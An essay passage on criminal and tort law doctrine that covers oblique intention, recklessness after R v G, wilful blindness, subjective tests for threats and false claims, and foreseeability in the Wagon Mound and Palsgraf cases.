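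The Court of Appeal chose between these views in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003). The defendants had thrown a student off a bridge into a river. He could not swim, and he drowned. The judge told the jury, in effect, to find an intention to kill if death was virtually certain and the defendants had appreciated that it was. The Court of Appeal held that this went too far because the rule was still one of evidence, but it upheld the murder convictions. Lord Justice Rix remarked that once a defendant appreciates that death is virtually certain, there is very little difference between a rule of evidence and a rule of law. The Supreme Court later also treated foresight as evidence of intention in *R v Jogee*, a case about accomplices.

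Rix's remark is probably true of most trials. Jurors who are sure that a defendant knew the victim would drown will rarely doubt that he meant it to happen. But it is hard to see what the foresight is supposed to be evidence of. If a defendant admits knowing that someone would die, and the jury believes that he did not want the death, there is no further fact about his mind for the jury to discover. The only remaining question is whether the state of mind he has described is intention.

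The Law Commission's 2006 wording also says that a jury "may" find intention. Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth, both professors of criminal law, objected that this wording gave jurors no guidance on when to decline to do so. The Law Commission had said it accepted this discretion in order to avoid a more complex set of rules.

### The bomb on the aircraft

In a standard example, a man hides a time bomb in cargo he has insured, so that the aircraft carrying it will blow up over the sea and he can claim the money. He has nothing against the crew and would be glad if they survived, but he knows they won't. In 1875 a real swindler planned to sink an insured ship in a similar way, but his bomb went off early on the quay at Bremerhaven and killed about eighty people.

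The bomber neither aims to kill the crew nor needs their deaths to get the money, since the insurer will pay for lost cargo whether or not a pilot dies. If murder required purpose, he would not be guilty of it. Lawyers say that he has oblique intention, a term from Jeremy Bentham. Under *Woollin*, jurors may find that he intended to kill, because the deaths were virtually certain and he knew it. The remote chance of someone surviving makes no difference. Bridge had made the same point in *Moloney* about a man who boards a plane to Manchester to escape pursuit. The man intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be and the plane might divert to Luton.

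Now suppose that the insurance bomber is bad at making bombs and knows that this one has only a one in ten chance of going off. It goes off and kills everyone aboard. Before take-off, the probability of their deaths was about 0.1, far below virtual certainty. Read literally, the *Woollin* direction would prevent jurors from finding intention. Yet the bomber was trying to blow up the aircraft just as much as someone with a reliable bomb would be. People can intend things that they think unlikely, as a marksman does when he takes a very long shot at an enemy. And although the deaths were unlikely overall, they were almost certain if the bomb went off.

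The Law Commission's 1993 draft bill dealt with this problem. Under it, a person would intend a result he did not aim at if he knew that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events if he were to succeed" in causing something else he did aim at. The bomber aims at an explosion in mid-air and knows that the crew will die if he succeeds, so he intends their deaths however unreliable the bomb is. A terrorist who gives a warning so that everyone can leave the building is different, because his plan can succeed without killing anyone.

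This wording works only if the explosion counts as something the bomber aims at. It does, because people aim at the means they choose as well as at their final goals, and formal definitions of intention have to capture this too. If a court considered only his final goal, the money, he could say that he might have got it without the crew dying, for instance if the damaged aircraft had come down gently on the water and then sunk with its cargo. The Commission's 2006 wording left out the condition about success and referred only to what the defendant thought was a virtually certain consequence of his action. Taken literally, it would again let the incompetent bomber escape a murder conviction.

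### The burning house

The opposite problem arises when the test covers someone who seems innocent. Suppose a father is trapped with his small child at the top of a burning house. The fire will certainly kill the child. A fall from the window almost certainly will too, but it offers a slight chance of survival, so he throws the child out. The child dies. As in the aircraft case, death was virtually certain and the father knew it.

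If foreseeing a death as virtually certain counts as intending it, the father intended to kill and needs a defence. English courts have been reluctant to provide one. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), they rejected a plea of necessity from two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. If foresight is only evidence of intention, jurors can acquit the father by declining to find that he intended the death. Jeremy Horder, a law professor, called this kind of latitude "moral elbow-room".

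It may produce the right verdict, but in a roundabout way. The father differs from the bomber in his reason for acting and in what would have happened to the child otherwise. A jury that acquits him on these grounds is judging his conduct morally and presenting that judgement as a finding about his state of mind. Another jury might reach a different verdict on the same facts, and neither would have to give reasons.

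In 2005 the Law Commission's consultation paper *A New Homicide Act for England and Wales?* suggested a more explicit solution. One of its two possible definitions of intention included foresight of virtual certainty but added that people do not intend a result that it was their specific purpose to avoid. This protects a father who is trying to prevent his child's death. It is less clear that it protects him if the window is lower and he expects the fall to break the child's legs but not to kill, yet the child dies. He was not trying to avoid broken legs, which he accepted in order to save the child's life, and an intention to cause really serious injury is enough for murder.

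The Court of Appeal decided a real case of this kind in *Re A* (2000). Surgeons wanted to separate conjoined twins, known in court as Jodie and Mary. The operation would kill Mary almost at once, but without it both girls would probably die within months. Two of the three judges reasoned from *Woollin* that the surgeons would intend Mary's death, but held that necessity justified the operation. The third, Lord Justice Robert Walker, did not think the surgeons would have the intention required for murder. The majority's approach has an advantage over leaving the decision to a jury's discretion, because judges who allow a defence must say when it applies. They confined the necessity defence to very unusual circumstances, so it is uncertain how far it would help the father.

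### Should the law treat the two states alike?

Glanville Williams, a Cambridge criminal lawyer, argued in *Oblique Intention* (1987) that the law should treat a consequence that someone knows to be certain as intended, without leaving jurors to infer a further state of mind. The aircraft example is a good reason to agree. The bomber chose to do something he knew would cause the deaths, and his indifference to them does not obviously make him better than someone who kills out of hatred. Killing strangers for money without caring about them may even be worse. A rule that depended on desire would also encourage defendants to say that they had hoped for a miracle, which prosecutors could seldom disprove.

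Williams did not want to extend this treatment to consequences that a person thinks merely probable. Lord Diplock had been willing to do so in *Hyam*, where he saw no difference in law between wanting a result and knowing that it is likely. (He dissented for another reason, since he thought murder should require an intention to kill or endanger life.) Extending intention to likely results leaves very little room for recklessness. Knowing that a result is certain is different, because the person cannot claim to have been gambling on a better outcome.

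The philosopher Antony Duff gave a reason to distinguish foreseeing a result from intending it. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), he proposed a test of failure, under which someone acts with the intention of causing a result if the action would have failed, at least in part, had the result not happened. The insurance bomber's plan would still have succeeded if the crew had somehow parachuted to safety. But if he had planted the bomb to kill the pilot, his plan would have failed if the pilot had survived.

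Duff's test identifies a real difference, but it doesn't follow that the bomber should escape a murder conviction. Duff distinguished results that people intend from those they bring about intentionally, and he accepted that people can be responsible as intentional agents for side effects they foresee as certain. But the test does show that saying the bomber "intended" the deaths uses the word in a wider sense than usual. Tadros made a similar complaint about the Law Commission's definition. He suggested defining intention narrowly and then listing other states of mind that also suffice for murder.

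The doctrine of double effect gives the distinction more moral weight. Catholic theologians developed it from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. On the usual account, an act with a bad effect can be permissible if it is not wrong in itself, the agent does not aim at the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. A doctor may therefore give a dying patient the morphine needed to relieve pain, even if it will shorten the patient's life. Mr Justice Devlin told a jury much the same in the trial of Dr John Bodkin Adams in 1957. But a doctor may not relieve pain by killing the patient. In 1992 a jury convicted Dr Nigel Cox of attempted murder after he injected a patient in agony with potassium chloride, which stops the heart and does not treat pain.

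These medical cases are the best evidence that purpose matters even when two people foresee the same death. But the doctrine excuses people only when they also have a sufficiently good reason for causing the harm, and insurance money cannot justify killing a crew. The doctrine's supporters can therefore agree with Williams that the aircraft bomber is as guilty as any other murderer.

In 1967 Philippa Foot raised a further problem with relying on purpose. She imagined a party of cave explorers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the only exit. Water is rising behind them, and they have a stick of dynamite. They could claim that they intend only to blow him to pieces and merely foresee his death. Hardly anyone would accept this, although strictly speaking they need the exit clear and do not need him dead. Duff's test has the same difficulty, since their plan would not fail if he miraculously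 survived. Defenders of the distinction between intending and foreseeing usually reply that some effects are too closely connected to separate, but it has proved very hard to say how close the connection must be. Williams's proposed rule avoids the problem by including foreseen certainties in what a person intends.

### The American answer and the English review

The *Model Penal Code* avoids much of this dispute by making it murder to kill knowingly, so jurors do not have to decide whether knowledge amounts to intention. The insurance bomber is guilty under this rule, and so is the burglar on the roof, since the Code's definition depends on his belief about the drop rather than its actual height.

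Other provisions of the Code cover the harder cases. The father in the burning house kills knowingly, but he can rely on a separate defence for people who cause harm to avoid a greater one. The man with the unreliable bomb does not kill knowingly, since he thinks it will probably fail, but he is still a murderer under the Code because he acts recklessly with extreme indifference to human life. English law has no murder by extreme recklessness, so an English court can convict him of murder only if the definition of intention covers his state of mind. The Code's approach seems better, because jurors can decide what the defendant knew before anyone considers whether he was justified.

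England may still change its law. In 2006 the Law Commission recommended putting the existing approach to intention into a statute, but the government did not implement the Commission's proposals on homicide offences. In December 2024 the Ministry of Justice asked the Commission to look again. In August 2025 the Commission invited evidence on whether Parliament should define the mental elements of murder and manslaughter, and if so how.

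In June 2026 the Law Commission proposed dividing murder into two degrees. Under the proposals in its *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026), first-degree murder would require an intention to kill and would carry the mandatory life sentence. Killing with an intention to cause serious injury would be second-degree murder, with a maximum sentence of life. Reckless manslaughter would cover people who unreasonably take a risk they know could cause death or serious injury. The state of mind the trial judge described to Woollin's jury on the second day would fall into this last category.

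The summary proposes no definition of intention, although a definition would matter more under the new structure. At present jurors need not decide whether a murderer foresaw death or only serious injury, because either is enough. Under the proposals, the aircraft bomber would receive a mandatory life sentence only if knowing that the crew would die counts as intending to kill them. The consultation closed on 30 September. The Law Commission expects to publish a further paper on defences and sentencing in summer 2027 and its final report in 2028 (*Law of homicide*, 2026).

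## R v G: whether the accused must have seen the risk

One night in August 2000, two boys aged 11 and 12 who were camping out went into the yard of a shop. They lit some newspapers they found there, threw them under a large wheelie bin and left. The fire spread from the bin to the shop and the buildings next to it, causing about £1 million of damage. According to Seneviratne's case note *Carry on Caldwell*, the boys first denied everything and then admitted it. They said they had expected the papers to burn themselves out on the concrete, and that it never crossed their minds that the building might catch fire.

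The prosecution charged the boys with arson, alleging that they had been reckless about damaging property. *Woollin* dealt with a death that the killer foresees, but these boys said they had not foreseen any damage to the shop. The trial judge told the jury that this did not matter. As the law then stood, the boys were reckless if the risk would have been obvious to an ordinary prudent person, with no allowance for their age or immaturity. The jury convicted them, and they received a one-year supervision order. On their appeal, *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords reconsidered whether people can be reckless about a risk they have not noticed.

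### From Cunningham to Caldwell

The older rule came from the Court of Criminal Appeal's *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957). Cunningham, who was short of money, tore a gas meter off the cellar wall of an empty house and took eight shillings from it. He did not turn off the gas, although there was a stop tap within two feet of the meter. The gas seeped through a loosely cemented rubble wall and partly asphyxiated Sarah Wade, who was asleep next door. The prosecution charged him under a statute that made it a crime to "maliciously" cause someone to take a noxious substance and so endanger their life. The trial judge told the jury that "malicious" meant wicked.

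The appeal court quashed the conviction. Stealing from the meter was wicked, but it was a separate crime, for which Cunningham had already received six months in prison. To be guilty of endangering Mrs Wade, he must have intended injury, or foreseen that removing the meter might injure someone and removed it anyway. Like the felony murder rule, the trial judge's direction let the wrongfulness of one crime stand in for the fault required for another.

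In the Criminal Damage Act 1971, Parliament replaced "maliciously" with "reckless" but did not define the new word. The courts kept to *Cunningham* at first, though they had trouble with people who acted in a temper. In *R v Parker* (1977), Parker broke a telephone by smashing the handset down on it, and said he had not realised he might cause damage. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction because he had closed his mind to an obvious risk. Crosby (2008), in *Recklessness*, objects that nobody can shut out a thought without first having it, and doubts that Parker had it even for a moment.

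The House of Lords changed the test in *R v Caldwell* (1981). Caldwell had a grievance against a hotel owner, got drunk and set fire to the hotel while about ten guests were staying there. He admitted damaging the building but denied being reckless about the guests' lives, since he had been too drunk to think of them. The Lords could have decided the case on his drunkenness alone, because they had held in *DPP v Majewski* (1976) that getting yourself drunk is no defence to a crime of recklessness. But Lord Diplock, for a majority of three to two, broadened the test. Under his version, a person was reckless about damage if the act created an obvious risk of it and the person either recognised some risk and went ahead, or gave no thought to the possibility.

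Diplock doubted that jurors could tell, beyond reasonable doubt, whether someone drunk or in a rage had briefly noticed a risk. He also thought that failing to consider an obvious risk could be as blameworthy as seeing it and ignoring it.

His wording did not cover a person who considered whether there was a risk and wrongly decided there was none, because that person had neither recognised the risk nor failed to think about it. A martial arts enthusiast named Shimmen tried to use this gap after he broke a shop window while aiming a kick near it to impress his friends. The court convicted him because he thought he had reduced the risk as far as possible, but not eliminated it. The legal scholar Diane Birch pointed out that someone who saw no need for precautions might therefore go free, while someone who saw the danger and took incompetent precautions would not.

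### Elliott v C: a child who could not have seen the risk

The defendant in *Elliott v C* (1983) was a 14-year-old girl of below average intelligence. She poured white spirit on the floor of a garden shed and set it alight, destroying the shed. The magistrates found that she would not have realised the danger however much she had thought about it. They read *Caldwell* as covering only risks that would have been obvious to the particular defendant, so they acquitted her.

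The prosecutor appealed, and the Divisional Court held that she should have been convicted. Lord Justice Goff did not think she had deliberately disregarded the risk or been mindlessly indifferent to it. But Lord Diplock had referred to what was obvious to an ordinary prudent person, and the judges thought they had no authority to qualify his words.

Diplock's reason for widening recklessness does not support this result. A drunk or angry adult is plausibly to blame for not thinking, because he could have thought and would then have seen the danger. The girl would not have seen it even if she had thought. Convicting her amounted to punishing her for understanding less than an adult, and she had no fair opportunity, in Hart's sense, to avoid that punishment.

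Later courts nevertheless followed the decision. In 1984 the Court of Appeal refused to let a jury compare a 15-year-old with others of his age. In *R v Coles* (1995), a boy of 15 had set fire to a barn where his friends were sleeping. The court agreed that the jury should not hear a psychologist's evidence about his ability to foresee the danger.

### The return to awareness

In *R v G*, the Lords abandoned Diplock's test for criminal damage and quashed the boys' convictions. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases*, everyone accepted by then that neither boy had appreciated the risk. The Lords took their new definition of recklessness from a 1989 draft criminal code. Under that definition, a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk.

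Lord Bingham accepted that someone who overlooks an obvious risk may be guilty of "stupidity or lack of imagination", but he did not think either failing should expose a person to conviction for a serious crime. He also gave weight to signs that the direction had offended the jury's sense of fairness.

The Lords could have kept *Caldwell* and compared a child with a reasonable child of the same age. Bingham rejected this compromise because it would still allow a conviction without a culpable state of mind. He also thought it anomalous to make allowances for children but not for adults with learning disabilities, and extending the allowances would force courts to decide which other characteristics counted. The legal scholar Dori Kimel replied that the comparison with disabled adults showed how the test should be modified, which was to ask, as the magistrates did in *Elliott*, whether the risk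 would have been obvious to this defendant if he had thought about it. That test would have protected the girl in *Elliott*, but it is less certain that it would have protected the boys, since many 12-year-olds who stopped to think would realise that burning paper can set fire to a bin.

In practice, the change is smaller than it looks. In *Booth v CPS* (2006), a pedestrian ran across a road to meet a friend and collided with a car, and magistrates convicted him of recklessly damaging it. His lawyer argued that if he had thought of any risk, it was the risk to himself. The High Court upheld the conviction because the magistrates were entitled to find that he had closed his mind to the risk. Crosby suspects that the judges were really applying an objective test, and probably few people running across a road think about damaging a car. The exception for drink also survives. In *Criminal Damage*,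 the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that *Majewski* still applies, so Caldwell would probably still lose today.

Some English offences that do not require recklessness also punish people for risks they did not notice. In *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist failed for several minutes to notice that the tube supplying his patient with oxygen had come loose. The patient died, and the House of Lords upheld a conviction for manslaughter by gross negligence. In the same year as *R v G*, Parliament passed the Sexual Offences Act 2003, under which a sincere belief that the other person consented is no defence to rape unless it is reasonable. Previously, a man could escape conviction if he honestly believed the other person consented, even if his grounds were absurd. The stricter rule is easier to defend for rape than for arson, because the man can ask whether the other person consents.

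### Can failing to notice be a fault?

Suppose an ordinary adult had lit the newspapers in the same yard, for fun, without thinking about the shop. If asked whether it might catch fire, he would have said yes at once. Under *R v G* he would not be reckless, but he may still be to blame.

H. L. A. Hart would allow the state to punish him. In an essay of 1961, later included in *Punishment and Responsibility*, Hart criticised the Cambridge lawyer J. W. C. Turner, who had argued that there is nothing to blame in a mind that is blank about a risk. (Turner probably also wrote the definition adopted in *Cunningham*, although the court credited it to another Cambridge lawyer, Courtney Kenny.) Hart replied that people have some control over what they attend to, much as they have over their movements. "I didn't think" is often a confession rather than an excuse. He proposed two questions for a court:

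- Did the accused fail to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken?
- Could the accused, with his or her own mental and physical capacities, have taken them?

The adult in the yard fell short of the ordinary standard and could have met it, so the answer to both of Hart's questions is yes. The girl in *Elliott* also fell short, but she could not have met the standard, so Hart would not punish her. The boys' liability would depend on what they were capable of realising. Under *Caldwell*, courts in effect asked only Hart's first question. In 2006 the Law Commission proposed adding the second to the law of manslaughter, by convicting people of gross negligence manslaughter only if they had the capacity to appreciate the risk.

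Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, American criminal law theorists, would acquit the adult as well as the children. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), they argue that people are culpable only when they choose to impose a risk they are aware of, for reasons that do not justify it. The adult made no such choice. He could not have decided to notice the danger, because to decide that he would already have had to be thinking of it. He might be culpable for an earlier act, such as getting drunk when he knew that drink makes him careless with fire, but they would then blame him for the risk he knowingly took when he started drinking.

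Alexander and Ferzan also object to the reasonable person standard. The reasonable person can't have exactly the adult's thoughts at that moment, or he would have missed the danger too, and he can't know everything, or he would have no need to estimate risks. He must therefore have some of the adult's beliefs and some that the court supplies, and they see no principled way to choose which. Bingham similarly worried about which characteristics to give a reasonable child. The same problem affects tort law's test of foreseeable harm and any formal measure of blame that relies on what an agent should have believed.

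Much of this dispute is about what it means to say that the adult could have noticed the risk. Hart means that the adult has the ordinary ability to notice such things and nothing prevented him from using it. Alexander and Ferzan ask what could have prompted him to use it on that occasion. But when someone takes a risk consciously, courts assume that he could have chosen otherwise, without requiring proof that he could have done so with exactly the motives he had at that moment. He was at least aware of the reason against acting, which supports punishing him more heavily but is a weaker argument for acquitting people who did not notice the risk. Unless the anaesthetist in *Adomako* had knowingly let his attention wander, Alexander and Ferzan would have to regard him as blameless for the death, which is difficult to accept of someone whose job was to watch the patient.

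Antony Duff argued in a 1980 article that a person can be reckless partly because he does not notice a risk, if the failure shows "practical indifference" to the people at risk. For Duff, the fault lies in the person's attitude, and what people notice depends partly on what they care about. A bridegroom who forgets his own wedding shows how little it matters to him, even though he did not choose to forget it.

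On this view, it matters why the adult in the yard gave no thought to the shop. If he was enjoying the flames and didn't care about other people's property, he is as reckless as someone who saw the danger and carried on. If he lit the papers to signal for help for an injured friend, his oversight doesn't show that he was indifferent to it. The girl in *Elliott* would probably escape liability, since she failed to see the danger because of her limited understanding. The boys are harder to judge, because children absorbed in a game often forget about other people without being callous.

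Duff's approach explains why rage seems a worse excuse than shock, but it is hard to apply in court. Jurors may have to guess what the defendant would have done if he had noticed the risk. Birch observed that the best evidence is often how he behaved on other occasions, but the rules of evidence have usually kept juries from hearing it. Crosby thinks the task is no harder than deciding what was in someone's mind, and she would like courts to ask directly why the defendant gave the risk no thought. She would call callous people reckless and careless people only negligent.

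Her distinction lets us accept part of Hart's view and part of Duff's. A parent who forgets a baby in a hot car may love the child and still deserve some punishment for negligence, but it would be wrong to condemn the parent as indifferent to the child's life. The test in *R v G* is simpler but less accurate, because it depends on whether the accused was aware of the risk. This seems reasonable for an offence such as arson, which has a maximum sentence of life, provided that less serious offences remain for people who could easily have noticed what they were doing.

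### Wilful blindness

The boys did not know about the risk because it never occurred to them. Other people suspect the truth but deliberately avoid confirming it. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and many courts treat it as knowledge.

The leading American definition comes from a civil case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied everything but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by its French rival SEB, and supplied the copies to American retailers. It had bought the SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design, and he failed to find SEB's patent. Pentalpha was liable for inducing the retailers to infringe the patent only if it knew that their sales infringed it.

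The Supreme Court ruled for SEB, eight to one. Justice Samuel Alito borrowed the doctrine of wilful blindness from criminal law, where prosecutors often use it against drug couriers who avoid looking in their luggage. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A courier who thinks a suitcase probably contains drugs, and asks the owner to lock it and keep the key, meets both requirements. A courier who sees some chance of drugs and carries the case anyway is only reckless, and one who suspects nothing, like the boys, is at most negligent.

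Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in dissent that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that Congress should decide whether to punish it in the same way. He was right as a matter of language, since a courier who is 80 per cent sure that a suitcase contains drugs does not know that it does. The best argument for the doctrine is practical. Without it, anyone running a criminal business could protect the staff by making sure nobody told them anything.

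Because wilful blindness requires deliberate steps to avoid knowledge, it does not catch people who are merely gullible, but this requirement can produce odd results. A courier who is 80 per cent sure and asks for a locked case is wilfully blind, but one who is just as sure and does not bother to look may not be. The *Model Penal Code* treats the two alike because its test of knowledge does not require deliberate steps.

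### Threats and false claims

Since 2015 the US Supreme Court has had to choose between subjective and objective tests in several other areas. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a man whose wife had left him posted violent lyrics on Facebook about killing her, attacking a school and cutting an FBI agent's throat. He said he was writing rap and found it therapeutic. The federal statute on threats did not specify a mental state, and the trial judge told jurors to convict if a reasonable person would foresee that readers would take the posts as threats.

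Chief Justice John Roberts held that this amounted to convicting Elonis for negligence, contrary to the presumption in *Morissette*. Proof that he meant the posts as threats or knew that readers would see them that way would be enough, but the Court did not decide whether recklessness would be. An appeal court still upheld his conviction in 2016 because it thought any rational jury would have found that he knew how readers would see the posts. The Supreme Court later relied on *Elonis* in *Ruan*, the opioid case.

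The Court returned to recklessness in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). The ABA Journal reported that Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer who repeatedly blocked him, and had created new accounts to continue. Colorado argued that it had to show only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, while Counterman argued that he must have intended a threat. The Court took a middle position, based on the constitutional protection of speech. The state must prove that the sender was aware that others could regard the messages as threatening violence and sent them anyway.

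Justice Elena Kagan's main reason for requiring a mental element was that an objective test could deter lawful speech. People who are unsure how a court will read their words may "swallow words that are in fact not true threats", she wrote in a passage quoted by First Amendment Watch. This reason had little to do with whether Counterman deserved punishment, since the requirement protects other speakers as well as the accused. Kagan acknowledged that it also has a drawback. A deluded sender who sincerely believes that his messages are welcome may terrify the recipient without being reckless. Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented, and Barrett would have kept the objective test.

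Subjective tests have helped defendants in the cases so far, but one helped the other side in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). The False Claims Act makes companies pay damages and penalties if they "knowingly" submit false claims for government money. Two pharmacy chains had to report their "usual and customary" prices to public health programmes, and whistleblowers accused them of reporting their higher list prices even though they sold many drugs at a discount. "Usual and customary" is ambiguous, and a lower court had ruled that a company could not act knowingly if its claims fitted an objectively reasonable reading of the rules, even if it had believed at the time that they were false.

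The Court unanimously rejected this defence. Justice Thomas imagined a driver who sees a sign saying "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". A police officer has told the driver that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable, and the other cars are all doing 48. If the driver then goes at 60, he cannot escape liability by pointing out that "reasonable" is vague. Similarly, whether a company acted knowingly depends on what it believed when it made the claim, not on an interpretation its lawyers thought of afterwards. Under the Act, a company also acts knowingly if it is deliberately ignorant or reckless about the truth, and Thomas cited *Global-Tech* to explain deliberate ignorance.

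Two boys who thought the fire would go out had been convicted under an objective test. Such a test would also have protected a company that thought it was cheating. When the case against SuperValu, one of the two chains, came to trial in 2025, the jury found that the company had knowingly submitted false claims but that these had not caused the government any loss, so the whistleblowers won no damages.

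## The Wagon Mound: foreseeability as a limit on compensation

The House of Lords rejected an objective test for arson in *R v G*, but an objective test is still normal in the tort of negligence, where it is based on what harm a reasonable person would have foreseen. The Privy Council made two leading decisions on this test after a fire in Sydney harbour. The owner of a burned wharf recovered nothing in negligence, but the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire won.

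Early on 30 October 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled a large amount of furnace oil into the harbour. The ship sailed that morning without anyone trying to disperse the oil, which had spread to a timber wharf about 600 feet away. The wharf's owner, Morts Dock, was using welding equipment there to refit a ship. Its works manager stopped the welding and asked the manager of the oil company where the *Wagon Mound* had been berthed whether it was safe to continue. The reply, and his own belief that furnace oil would not burn in the open, persuaded him that it was. Two days later, molten metal from the wharf set fire to cotton waste floating on a piece of debris. The cotton ignited the oil, and the fire severely damaged the wharf.

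Morts Dock sued Overseas Tankship, the company that had chartered the *Wagon Mound*. The trial judge found that the company did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that furnace oil would catch fire when spread on water. Viscount Simonds (1961) observed in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* that Morts Dock's own case supported this finding. Its lawyers had insisted, only because the spill had burned, that the ship must have spilled petrol.

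### The rule in Re Polemis

The Australian courts still ruled for Morts Dock because they followed an English decision, *Re Polemis* (1921). In that case a company had chartered a steamship to carry benzine and petrol, some of which leaked on the voyage. During unloading at Casablanca, the stevedores' rope knocked a board into the hold. The board struck a spark that ignited the vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship, which was worth nearly £200,000. Arbitrators found that a reasonable person would have expected a falling board to do some damage, but not to cause a spark. The Court of Appeal held the charterers liable for the ship anyway. It thought foresight mattered only in deciding whether someone had been negligent, and that a negligent person must pay for all the direct consequences.

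The spilled oil had also clogged Morts Dock's slipways. This damage was slight and Morts Dock did not claim for it, but under *Polemis* it was enough to make Overseas Tankship liable for the fire as well. One of the Australian judges remarked that an ordinary person, asked what caused the fire, would blame the oil spill without hesitation. Simonds replied that the same person would probably have added, "I never should have thought it possible."

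The Privy Council held that *Polemis* was no longer good law, and that a negligent defendant is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Simonds thought it unjust that a trivial lapse should make someone liable for every direct consequence, however grave. He also thought nobody could say clearly what "direct" meant. The House of Lords had already tried to confine *Polemis* to "immediate physical consequences", without explaining why those should be treated differently or where they ended.

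His best argument compared two victims of the same careless act. Both suffer the same unforeseeable damage, but one also suffers some minor foreseeable damage. Under *Polemis*, that victim could recover for everything and the other for nothing. In *The Wagon Mound*, the minor damage was oil fouling the wharf's slipway, and it is hard to see why that should entitle the owner to compensation for the fire.

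The argument from harshness is weaker, because damages in negligence do not depend on how careless the defendant was. A driver who glances away for a second may owe millions to a surgeon who can no longer operate. Merrills (1973), in *Policy and Remoteness*, also points out that someone has to bear the loss, and that the charterers in *Polemis* had been careless while the shipowners had done nothing wrong. But this comparison would favour the victim no matter how long or strange the chain of events was, and everyone in the *Wagon Mound* litigation agreed that liability must stop somewhere.

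Merrills suggests that the facts influenced both courts. In *Polemis*, the charterers' workers set fire to the charterers' own leaking cargo. In *The Wagon Mound*, the wind, the tide and Morts Dock's own welding came between the spill and the fire.

### The second action

The owners of the two damaged ships brought a separate claim, which the Privy Council decided in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966). The events were the same, but the evidence about what people could have known was different. Lord Reid, who gave the judgment, suggested a reason. If Morts Dock had proved that the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire, Overseas Tankship could have replied that Morts Dock's manager should have foreseen it too, since he had let the welding continue. At the time, a claimant's own negligence was a complete defence in New South Wales. The shipowners had not been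 welding, so they could argue that fire was foreseeable without exposing themselves to that defence.

The trial judge's findings, which H2O's *Wagon Mound No. 2* reproduces, were less absolute than those in the first action. The judge found that reasonable officers would have thought furnace oil very difficult to ignite on water. If they had considered the risk of fire, they would have thought it possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. The judge concluded that the damage was not reasonably foreseeable and rejected the negligence claim.

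Lord Reid accepted these findings but drew the opposite conclusion. *The Wagon Mound No.2*, a case summary, quotes a passage saying that the engineer ought to have known that such oil could ignite on water, and probably that it had done so before. (In 1950 the High Court of Australia had dealt with a ship damaged when oil caught fire on the water of another harbour, in *Eastern Asia Navigation Co. Ltd. v. Fremantle Harbour Trust Commissioners*.) A reasonable person may ignore a small risk for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. Here there was no such reason, because discharging the oil was an offence and wasted money, and a vigilant engineer could easily have stopped it.

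Reid had to distinguish *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit out of a ground had injured a woman in the road. The Lords had rejected her claim because the chance of such an injury was small. Reid had said there that he did not think it right to consider how difficult a precaution would be. Dias (1967), in *Trouble on Oiled Waters*, notes that Reid's statement in the second *Wagon Mound* case supersedes this remark.

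The spill was therefore a factual cause of all the damage, but the legal result depended on what a reasonable engineer would have known about furnace oil rather than on the beliefs of the actual engineer, who may not have thought about fire at all.

### Palsgraf: foreseeable victims

American judges had debated a similar limit in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Helen Palsgraf was waiting on a station platform in New York when two railway guards helped a man onto a moving train. They dislodged his parcel of fireworks, which was wrapped in newspaper. The fireworks exploded, and some scales at the other end of the platform fell and injured her. A jury awarded her $6,000, but New York's highest court overturned the award by four votes to three.

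Benjamin Cardozo, by then the court's chief judge, wrote for the majority that the guards might have been careless towards the man with the parcel but not towards Palsgraf. Nothing about a small parcel wrapped in newspaper suggested danger to someone standing so far away. He wrote, "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." People owe a duty of care only to those they could reasonably foresee endangering, so Palsgraf could not base her claim on a wrong to someone else.

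Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to create unreasonable danger, and that a careless act wrongs anyone it injures, even if nobody would have expected the injury. He agreed that liability must end somewhere, but he used proximate cause to set the limit and admitted that doing so was "practical politics" rather than logic. He thought courts should consider how far away the harm was, how many other causes intervened and whether anyone could have foreseen it. He would have let Palsgraf recover, because the explosion led directly to her injury and she was only a short distance away.

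Cardozo's rule alone would not have defeated Morts Dock's claim. The company was a foreseeable victim, since anyone could see that oil might foul its slipways. Cardozo left open whether a person foreseeably at risk of one kind of harm can recover for another, and the Privy Council held that they cannot. Simonds adapted a phrase about negligence "in the air", which Cardozo had borrowed from an English textbook. He wrote that there is also no such thing as "liability in the air", because liability is always for some particular damage.

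According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lawyers still disagree about whether legal cause is a question of policy, as Andrews thought, or of causal fact. The two *Wagon Mound* decisions are difficult to explain as findings about causation alone, because both concerned the same fire, with the same causes.

### Kind, manner and extent

Later courts had to decide how closely the harm must match what a reasonable person would have foreseen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked or dropped a lamp into the hole. Paraffin vapour exploded and badly burned him. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but a child playing with a lamp might well burn himself. The House of Lords held that this foreseeable risk of burns was enough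 for liability, even though the exact way the burns happened was unforeseeable.

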